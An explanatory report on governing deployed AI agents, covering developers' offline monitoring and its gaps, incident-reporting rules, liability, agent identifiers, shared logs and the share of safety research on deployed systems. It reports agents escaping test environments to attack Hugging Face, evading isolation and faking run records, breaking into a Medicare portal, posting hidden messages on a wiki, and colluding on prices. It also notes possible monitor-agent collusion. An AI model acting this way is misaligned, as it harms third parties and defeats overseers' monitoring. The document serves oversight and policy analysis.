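Nearly all of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, except those from Chinese developers, which use their own models. Staufer and colleagues see a danger of shared faults in this, but also an advantage, because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. Three companies also therefore hold much of the raw record of what the world's agents do.

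Customers often see far less. Ten of the 30 agents gave users detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning, while 12 either offered no way to monitor use or only notified users when they reached a limit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found monitors caught 80% of misbehaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning and 52% when they couldn't.

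### How developers monitor their own agents

Frontier developers probably watch their internal agents more closely than anyone watches the wholesaler's agents, so their monitoring gives an idea of the best available. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how it works. After an agent has acted, a second model reads the record and flags anything suspicious. Filters discard some flags, and human reviewers judge the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI test the monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented records of harmful actions that a misaligned model might take.

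Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies GovAI knows of that have published anything about this kind of monitoring, and what they publish isn't enough for outsiders to judge it. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently, but outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases.

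A short calculation shows why the missing figures matter. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%. Suppose a company's monitor reads 99% of agents' activity and flags 80% of the harmful actions in it. If 70% of those flags survive the filters and reviewers recognise 90% of the cases they see, the chance that a harmful action gets a response is

0.99 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50

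A company could truthfully publish the 80% figure while missing half of all harmful actions. The other numbers here are invented, because nobody outside the company knows the real ones. GovAI wants companies to publish most of them: the share of output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also wants companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble real ones. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the later stages, including human review.

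A high coverage figure can also be misleading. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped its monitoring, but its chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on the hacking tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face. The company has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. In March 2026, a METR employee who spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's monitoring found that it missed some kinds of agent traffic entirely.

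*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab where a small team audits only a minority of the cases that automated stages flag. The lab also recognises that the monitor and the agent could collude, since both are frontier models.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would have found the wholesaler's problem only after the 200 orders were gone, because it checks actions the agent has already taken. A quick review could still have warned the supplier, but a check before each action would have worked better. Charnock and colleagues describe software from Google that compares each proposed action with fixed rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. A rule requiring approval for every login to an outside system would have stopped this agent, but it would also interrupt the wholesaler's staff whenever the agent had a good reason to log in.

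### Who has to be told

If a reviewer does find something serious, the law may require a report. The rules differ in what counts as an incident and how quickly the developer must act:

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office of the European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
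| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The Act's harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | As above | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with model weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
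| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, reporting duties under EU law and SB 53 were already in force, although the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. New York's law still isn't in force.

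OpenAI has signed the EU Code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so it had until 25 July. It seems to have told the Commission in time, though this was a private briefing and may not have been a formal report. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before these became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

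Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, other experts think the attack falls outside the Act because research and testing before release are exempt. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's position has some support, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so the question may get an official answer.

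It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission after thousands of its agents used a German wiki as a message board, making 14,666 edits between May and July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). It did not file one about a security incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act doesn't make the threshold entirely clear. A company can therefore be genuinely unsure whether it must report an incident, and one that doesn't want to report can use the unclear threshold as an excuse.

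California's definition fits the Hugging Face attack less well. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury and one requires catastrophic harm, so only the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply. The agents got past controls meant to isolate them and practised faking the records of their own runs. But the deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether it did is debatable. If it did, OpenAI's 15 days to report it ended on 4 August. The form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, according to Goodwin. From January 2027 the state will also send its legislature and governor an anonymised report on such incidents every year, according to O'Melveny.

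The Medicare breach of June 2026 probably met none of these definitions, although the EU duty and SB 53 were both in force. It happened in Australia, nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The agent broke into someone else's system, and nothing published suggests that it deceived its developer. OpenAI appears to recognise the gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information.

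None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to tell the victim. Data protection laws usually put the duty to notify people on the organisation that held the data, which can't notify anyone about a breach it hasn't noticed. Nobody would have to report the wholesaler's case, because the loss is too small and nobody was injured. California's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that seldom checks for incidents will have few to report. Requiring developers to tell any organisation whose systems an agent has entered without permission, within two days of finding out, would fill much of this gap. OpenAI notified the New South Wales government quickly, which shows that this is feasible.

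### Fault, causation and proof

The supplier's most obvious legal claim is negligence, for which it would have to show that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused its loss. The wholesaler could answer that it only asked for a price comparison. The software firm could blame the model, and the model's developer could blame the firm for letting the model use any password it found. All three could point out that the supplier had left the password publicly accessible.

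Liability would depend largely on whether a careful company would have foreseen the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. But if every major lab knows that agents behave this way, none of them can easily say that it was surprised.

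Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Both claims rest on general law that long predates SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 violations, or about $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed. The state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those orders could cost the company much more than the penalties. No court has ruled yet, and penalties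 paid to the state wouldn't reimburse Hugging Face for rebuilding its servers.

Causation is harder to establish when several agents contribute to a loss. Suppose ten companies' agents query a supplier's order system at once, and it crashes because it can handle only six. Under the usual legal test, a defendant caused the harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's act. The system would still have crashed without any one of the agents, so by this test none of the ten companies caused the crash. To avoid this result, courts may instead ask whether each defendant's act was a substantial factor in the harm, and they sometimes hold each defendant liable for the whole loss. The supplier would still have to find out which companies the agents belonged to.

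The supplier's biggest problem is proof, because the companies it wants to sue hold most of the evidence. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A private company would usually have to file a lawsuit before it could force anyone to hand over logs, and some logs may no longer exist by then. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack already had gaps, mainly because the agents' working environments had reset or shut down early.

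### The EU's new product liability rules

Some victims in Europe will soon find it easier to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

Several rules in the EU Product Liability Directive suit AI agents well. Under Article 7, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control. Under Article 9, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and under Article 10 it must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if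 technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Under Article 12, a claimant can recover the full amount from any one of several liable companies.

The supplier can't use any of these rules. Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses or the loss of business data. But if a personal AI assistant deleted its owner's family photos, the owner could claim.

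The Directive also helps with the faulty component from case B, in which purchasing agents copied one another's misreading of a safety certificate. Anyone injured by the component could claim compensation from the manufacturer of the finished product without having to find out which agent made the mistake. The manufacturer would then have to settle with its suppliers who was at fault, and it has more money and better records than an injured customer.

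Other victims depend on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Collusion without an agreement

The price rise in case B involves no defective product, and competition law probably doesn't cover it either. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Ten buyers who each order more in a panic haven't agreed or coordinated with one another.

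The pricing agents described earlier are a closer case, because they kept prices high together. But they did it by watching each other's prices, which any company may do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that similar prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. There is another explanation if each agent has learned that price cuts provoke retaliation. Collusion that agents learn independently therefore seems to be largely legal, even though customers pay the same inflated prices as they would to a cartel.

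The law covers more conduct once companies have some contact with each other. In *Eturas* (2016), travel agencies used the same online booking system, whose operator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message and didn't object could be presumed to have taken part in collusion. Five shops that know their shared pricing service keeps their prices aligned might be in a similar position.

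Messages between agents would also count as contact. If a real company's agent had sent a competitor's agent the price proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 made in a simulated vending market, a competition authority could treat them as evidence of a concerted practice. The companies might say they knew nothing about the messages. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the court held that a company can be responsible for an outside contractor's collusion if it directed the contractor, knew of the plan, or could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. It isn't settled whether courts would treat an AI agent as a contractor, an employee or a tool. If they treated it as an employee or a tool, ignorance would be a much weaker defence.

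This gives companies a reason to keep records of what their agents tell competitors' agents, and authorities a reason to ask for those records. It doesn't help where the agents communicate only through prices. Those cases require changes to how the market works or a new law that prohibits the outcome.

### Would agent identifiers have helped?

An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes a separate identifier for each instance, meaning one running copy with its own user and history. A user account isn't enough because it doesn't identify which system is acting. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

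Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat identifiers as one part of a larger system, which they compare to road infrastructure. Driver training makes individual drivers safer, but traffic also needs lights, speed limits and number plates. Agents would similarly need ways to prove whom they act for, certificates that describe what they may do, channels for reporting incidents and methods for undoing mistakes. Like a number plate, an agent's identifier needn't reveal the owner's name to the public, but an authorised party could use it to look up the owner after an incident.

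If the wholesaler's agent had carried an identifier, the supplier could have traced the deleted orders to the wholesaler within hours. But an agent that logs in with someone else's password may present no identifier, and Chan and colleagues note that identifying data attached to content can be removed. To rely on identifiers, the supplier would have to refuse unidentified agents, which is difficult when many of them look like human visitors. Six of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index look to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Seven publish stable details that websites can check, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically.

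Uneven adoption of identification is most harmful when agents deal with each other. If 7 in 30 agents were identifiable and agents met at random, both sides would be identifiable in only about 5% of meetings (7/30 × 7/30). Large websites could speed up adoption by giving identified agents better access, much as browsers pushed websites towards encryption by warning visitors about unencrypted sites.

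Privacy is the main argument against making identifiers highly informative. Someone who sends an agent to research a disease or a divorce lawyer may not want every website to learn their name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities. Storing them in one place would create an especially valuable target for thieves, so the intermediary should hold as little as possible beyond the link between an identifier and its owner.

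### Shared logs and wider access to them

An identifier lets the supplier find the wholesaler, but an investigator still has to work out what happened. That could take weeks if the developer, the software firm and the wholesaler each number tasks differently and keep different details. Strauss and colleagues report that several monitoring tools, including the open standard OpenTelemetry, now use similar formats for traces, the step-by-step records of a system's operation. If every party also attached the same reference number to a task, the investigator could follow the task from the wholesaler's request to the deleted orders.

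However, a common format wouldn't make anyone keep or share the logs. Companies have some reason to keep fewer logs, since a court may order them to hand over what they have. Charnock and colleagues cite a US federal court that made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. A minimum storage period would remove the advantage of deleting logs early. The logs should also be stored where the agent can't change them. But complete records of what agents do for people are a privacy risk, so it would make sense to keep records of logins, payments and deletions for years and most conversations for only weeks.

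Strauss and colleagues propose a tiered system for opening these records to outsiders, modelled partly on the reporting of financial trades. Companies with high-risk applications would provide three streams of data:

- event logs with statistical noise added to protect individuals
- traces of how the system operated
- descriptions of each model, including its version, training methods and known limitations

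Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

The academic tier wouldn't have solved the supplier's problem, because noise that hides individuals also hides single incidents. But it might have revealed a pattern, such as agents of a certain type starting to use exposed passwords hundreds of times a week. An auditor or regulator with access to the full records could then have investigated and warned people before the supplier lost anything.

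Companies object that such records contain trade secrets, and some records do. The order in which a software firm's agent tries its tools may be the most valuable thing the firm owns. Other industries manage similar risks. Charnock and colleagues describe inspectors who work in secured rooms on company computers, and senior US bank examiners who can't take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. These precautions work for a few auditors but would be hard to extend to hundreds of academics, who should probably get samples that leave out details like the order of tool use.

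Strauss and colleagues also want safe harbours that protect companies from liability when they share data, and researchers when they investigate. They compare these to the rules for US banks, which must report suspicious transactions. Banks face penalties if they fail to report, but are protected from civil lawsuits over reports they make in good faith. For AI, the protection should cover sharing data but not the underlying harm. Otherwise the software firm could hand over its logs and avoid paying for the supplier's lost orders. Bank reports are also strictly confidential, and if AI reports were too, the victim would again not learn what happened.

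### Stopping an agent that belongs to someone else

If the supplier had noticed the first deletion, it could have changed the password and locked the agent out, but it couldn't have stopped the agent from trying other suppliers. The wholesaler could have done that if someone had been awake. According to Staufer and colleagues, there is a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all of its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so people hesitate when only one agent is misbehaving.

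These controls work within a single product. If the agent had already passed the password to another company's agent, stopping the first would have achieved little. To stop agents across companies, providers would need an identifier for the agents involved, a contact at each provider who can be reached at night, and an agreement on who can order a stop. They would also have to act within hours, given how fast the attack on Hugging Face spread.

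Because so many agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, a first version would need only three developers to take part. They could refuse requests from a particular agent, whichever company had built it. This wouldn't reach agents running on published weights, but it would cover most of the products in the Index. It would also give three companies the power to shut down other firms' businesses, including their competitors'. Criminals would try to misuse it by raising false alarms, which could shut down a hospital's scheduling agents or a rival's online shop.

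A narrow version would limit that danger. If a verified organisation complained, a developer could suspend one instance of an agent for an hour and tell its owner, who could appeal immediately. A mistaken suspension would then interrupt one agent's work for an hour. The developer would need a decision by a public authority to suspend hundreds of agents, or to suspend agents for longer.

Chan and colleagues observe that tools for reversing an agent's actions, unlike identifiers, are useful to a company even if few others adopt them. With a recent backup, the supplier could have restored its 200 orders the next morning and avoided most of the $300,000 loss, but the wholesaler would still have the supplier's confidential price list.

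## How much safety research concerns deployed systems

When companies keep their records closed, outside researchers have little to study, which may help explain a claim common in debates about AI governance, that only about 4% of AI safety research concerns deployed systems. The claim misstates a figure from a 2025 paper by Strauss and colleagues, which also proposed tiered access to company records. The paper's 4% is a share of all the generative AI papers that five companies wrote, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A rough correction from the paper's own data puts the share of safety papers at about 16%. Even that number only reflects the topics researchers write about, and a newer count suggests that very few safety papers use evidence from systems in real use.

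### Where the 4% comes from

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had at least one author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The team found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open research database, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

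The search for safety papers began with a keyword filter, which kept every paper whose title or abstract contained at least one of 23 terms, such as "safety", "bias", "risk" or "testing". About half of the papers passed. A language model then checked these and rejected roughly two-thirds, which left 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability".

Many computer science papers have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half a paper. Weighted this way, the collection contains 5,105 papers, 1,527 from companies and 3,578 from universities. The safety papers total 693, with 255 from companies and 438 from universities.

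A language model also sorted the safety papers into eight categories, including one for post-deployment risks. That category could have answered the question directly. But the model had filed several papers on persuasion and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them) under other headings, such as alignment. Strauss and colleagues therefore ran separate keyword searches for eight high-risk areas, from medicine to copyright, and they searched all the generative AI papers, not just the ones about safety. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, again weighted by authorship:

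67 / 1,527 ≈ 4%  and  217 / 3,578 ≈ 6%

The confusion over what the 4% refers to began with the researchers' own public summary of their work, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025). The summary first gives the 4% as a share of generative AI papers. It later claims that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at pre-deployment concerns, which would make the other 4% a share of safety papers.

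The second version can't be right. Four per cent of the companies' 255 safety papers is about 10. But the searches found 24 company papers on accuracy alone, and 55% of all the accuracy papers counted as safety research. If that rate holds for companies, they wrote about 13 safety papers on accuracy, before counting the other seven areas.

### A rough correction

Strauss and colleagues also report what percentage of the papers in each area counted as safety research. Multiplying that percentage by the number of papers gives an estimate of the safety papers in each area, shown in the last column:

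| Area | Some of the search terms | University papers | Company papers | Safety share | Safety papers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician | 53 | 9 | 26% | 16 |
| Misinformation | phishing, disinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% | 23 |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% | 29 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% | 8 |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 15 | 7 | 85% | 19 |
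| Behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion | 16 | 6 | 38% | 8 |
| Commerce | marketing, hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% | 6 |
| Copyright | copyrighted material, data attribution | 3 | 2 | 94% | 5 |
| Total | | 220 | 70 | | 114 |

The total of 114 is about 16% of the 693 safety papers. The same method gives roughly 12% for companies and 19% for universities, assuming that company and university papers in each area were equally likely to concern safety.

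This estimate is rough because Strauss and colleagues don't state whether the safety percentages use the same weighting as the paper counts. A paper on false medical advice might also match two searches and be counted twice, in which case the true share is below 16%. The rows add up to 220 and 70, but the published totals are 217 and 67. Rounding or a few double-counted papers could explain the difference. The upper limit is firmer. If all 67 company papers were about safety, they would make up 26% of the companies' safety papers.

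Later versions of the paper don't resolve these questions. A reader spotted an error in the initial working paper, but the table of risk areas is the same in Strauss and colleagues' version of 30 April 2025 and in the later revision. Their peer-reviewed article, published in the journal IEEE Access in 2026, uses the same 9,439 and 1,178 papers, but in its abstract they call the smaller group "risk and reliability" papers. That name is better because the group includes so much work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up.

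### What the search terms catch and miss

The searches select papers by topic, so the results don't show whether a paper studied a system in use. A paper that tests a model for hallucinations in a laboratory counts, even if no customer used the model. A paper on a new model for reading company accounts also counts if its abstract contains the word "financial". This helps explain why only 18% of the finance papers concern safety. The search terms for the behaviour area include reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. But Strauss and colleagues list reward hacking under alignment in their own eight categories, and they label alignment "pre-deployment".

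The searches also miss relevant work. The listed medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the searches could easily miss a study of the advice chatbots give patients. More seriously, no search covers AI agents, incidents, monitoring or AI systems that improve other AI systems. A paper about the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026 might not match any of the terms.

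The collection also leaves out most of the people who investigated that attack. METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute aren't among the eleven institutions, and neither is any Chinese developer. The collection includes their papers only when someone at a listed institution is a co-author.

Age is a further problem, because most research on agents was published after March 2025. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, found that 209 appeared in 2025 or later, including 58 in the first three months of 2026. Forty-seven dealt mainly with multi-agent systems. Only 14 dealt mainly with the "temporal" dimension, the smallest of the review's five groups, although change over time makes a deployed agent hard to assess.

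A footnote in Strauss and colleagues' paper gives a more direct estimate. They had two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, analyse the papers on testing and evaluation. The models estimated that around 15–35% of these papers dealt substantively with post-deployment issues, which o3 interpreted as work with real-world telemetry, user studies or live monitoring. Even at 15%, post-deployment testing papers alone would exceed 4% of all safety papers if testing papers made up 27% of the total. The estimate is weak because both models left many papers unclassified, and Claude labelled most of those pre-deployment when the researchers pressed it to decide.

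Strauss and colleagues' best evidence of a gap may be that they found only four papers in the whole collection on moderation and filtering, the systems that block harmful material in real products. Two of the four are about how Google screens advertisements.

### Why the other counts can't be swapped for this one

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI papers, 40 concern safety, and eight of those 40 study deployed systems. Safety is then 4% of AI research. Work on deployed systems is 20% of safety research but 0.8% of all AI research, so quoting a percentage without its denominator can make the same eight papers look like a respectable share or almost nothing.

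Several published percentages are easy to confuse because they are similar but measure different things. A count of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2019 and 2026 found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, or 4.2%. Of the safety papers, 53 concerned monitoring and 45 concerned multi-agent safety, which together also make up 4.2% of the safety papers. Neither figure is related to the 4% from Strauss and colleagues. The conference count also treats hallucinations and fairness as fields separate from safety, so its definitions would exclude much of the 16% calculated above. A 2% figure from Georgetown University, sometimes cited in the same discussions, measures safety's share of all AI research and gives no information about deployment.

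*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest groups were on improving human feedback in training (39%) and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (24%). The count can't show that companies neglect deployed systems, because it excluded work on reducing the risks of systems already in use. The review is more informative about multi-agent safety, since it looked for papers on the topic and found none, though DeepMind had published research on how agents interact in general.

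The most recent count comes closest to measuring how much safety research concerns deployed systems. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study examined whether safety research deals with racial harm, partly by looking at the kinds of evidence researchers use. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people, 0.8% (about 17 papers) drew on deployed systems, and 0.4% audited a system.

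That is one-twentieth of 16%, partly because of how Silva defines safety. Each paper could belong to only one class. Safety covered misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Discrimination and loss of privacy went under ethics, and the robustness of "narrow or deployed models" went under reliability. Studies of errors in a hospital's diagnostic software would therefore almost never count as safety research. Another reason for the low figure is that abstracts don't always mention where the data came from.

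Definitions probably don't explain the whole difference, however. Very few safety papers could use evidence from use even if 16% of them are about problems that arise there. For example, a researcher can measure how often a model invents court cases without seeing a lawyer's conversation with it.

| Count | Papers examined | Nearest figure for deployed systems | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 from five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | 4% for companies, 6% for universities | All generative AI papers |
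| Rough correction of the same data | 1,178 (693 after weighting) | 16% | Safety and reliability papers |
| Three-conference count | 55,794, from 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% on monitoring, 1.9% on multi-agent safety | Safety papers |
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 from three companies, 2022 to July 2024 | None on multi-agent safety; deployed systems left out | Papers on safe AI development |
| Silva | 69,290 from ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 0.8% | Safety papers |
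| *Beyond Component Testing* | 262, mostly since 2025 | 18% on multi-agent systems, 5% "temporal" | Papers on validating agents |

A good deal of research on deployed systems is also labelled as monitoring rather than safety. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that the number of such studies had been rising since 2019. The review suggests that well-known failures from around that time, such as Amazon's biased recruitment tool and an IBM system that recommended wrong cancer treatments, may have prompted the interest. More than a quarter of the studies were sources such as preprints, blog posts and tool documentation, which a count of conference papers would miss.

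According to Silva, AI ethics research grew out of studies of deployed systems in face analysis, health care and search. Silva found that 78% of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers. The low numbers for safety therefore partly reflect a division of labour between the two fields. But this division is a problem if the people who know how to study deployed systems rarely work on autonomous agents.

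### Why researchers might study deployed systems so little

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives first. A company that published a study of how its chatbot misleads patients could lose customers and give lawyers evidence to use against it. Facebook set a precedent when it withheld internal research on how its engagement-driven algorithms affected users.

Companies' fear of lawsuits over their products is unlikely to be the main reason that so little safety research concerns deployed systems. The share is 4% at companies and 6% at universities. If fear of lawsuits were the main cause, the gap should be much larger, because universities have no products to protect. Universities' lack of access to company records better explains their low share.

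Incentives help explain which problems companies choose. Papers on accuracy make up about 1.6% of the companies' output and 0.8% of the universities'. The other seven areas combined account for 3.0% of the companies' output and 5.4% of the universities'. A customer who gets wrong answers may cancel a subscription, so research on hallucinations pays for itself. Research on misinformation mostly protects people who aren't customers, and universities devote almost three times as large a share of their papers to it as companies do.

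Delaney and colleagues similarly considered whether each kind of safety research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so companies have good reason to keep working on it. The researchers found few or no papers on multi-agent safety and two other areas, and didn't expect companies' incentives to work on them to become much stronger. Progress there might be slow without money or effort from governments, charities or universities.

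Commercial pressure can be hard to separate from ordinary mistakes, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows. After the update, users began to complain that the model agreed with everything they said. According to the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI had given more weight to favourable user trials than to experts' doubts, and later admitted that it had no deployment tests that tracked sycophancy. The Project attributes the failure to competition for market share. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers it an honest technical error, because he thinks OpenAI's culture favours useful answers over keeping users engaged. Both explanations could be right, since a company in a hurry is more likely to make honest errors.

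Strauss and colleagues' other explanation is research culture. They trace work on alignment and evaluation to a philosophy that centres on unlikely but catastrophic futures and on the model itself as the source of danger. They argue that this leads researchers to look inside the model and pay little attention to the product around it. They note that OpenAI's early work addressed what happens after release, but that its focus later moved towards existential risks and profitable applications.

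This explanation is probably partly true, but the events of 2026 weaken it as a criticism. In spring 2025, Strauss and colleagues wrote of "speculative future dangers" that drew attention away from real deployments. A year later, autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face and a Medicare portal. Research on deception or power-seeking in laboratory models had concerned behavior that later occurred in live systems, although it would be counted as pre-deployment work.

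Deployment studies may also be scarce because they are slow. A researcher can run a benchmark in a few days and get a number that reviewers know how to judge, while a study of real users needs a company's permission, a privacy review and perhaps months of observation. Researchers whose careers depend on publishing several papers a year may therefore prefer benchmarks, which would help explain why 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics.

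### Work that never becomes a paper

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why AI companies might not publish their safety research. Publishing can help competitors, because the same methods often make models more capable. It can also show attackers which defences they have to get around, or have implications for national security, and sometimes researchers don't want to spend weeks writing up the work. Strauss and colleagues found that publications from Google DeepMind fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a Financial Times report that the company was slowing research releases to keep its competitive edge. They add that DeepMind had also gone from being purely a research laboratory to developing a product, Gemini.

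Some company work on deployed systems is public but hard to count. Anthropic has used its tool Clio to study how people use Claude, and in April 2025, just after the collection ends, it published an analysis of the values Claude expresses in real conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also publish threat reports. One from Anthropic in spring 2025 described people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware, the theft of login details and a network of fake social media accounts for political influence. Strauss and colleagues counted research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but left out system cards, which contain much of what those companies disclose about safety.

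Counting more internal studies and threat reports could change the result a lot. By the rough method above, about 32 of the companies' 255 weighted safety papers (12%) concern deployment risks. If the companies had another 100 internal studies and threat reports on deployed systems, the share would rise to 37% (132 of 355). The 100 is an invented figure, and nobody outside the companies knows the real one.

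Still, an internal study is of little use to a regulator or customer who can't read it. Threat reports provide evidence that no outsider could have gathered, but the companies choose which cases to describe, and a handful of cases doesn't show how common the misuse is. Strauss and colleagues also object that such reports deal almost entirely with malicious users. The reports contain little about harm from ordinary, profitable use, such as a companion chatbot that teenagers can't stop using.

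### Do paper counts measure neglect?

OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in GPT-4o is a reason to doubt that more research alone would make deployed systems safer. Anthropic researchers had published papers on sycophancy in 2022 and 2023, and one of them found that both people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes favour a convincingly written, agreeable answer over a correct one. OpenAI had also researched related problems such as emotional reliance, but it conceded that this work hadn't "yet become part of the deployment process". More research would have made little difference, because the company wasn't using the knowledge it had.

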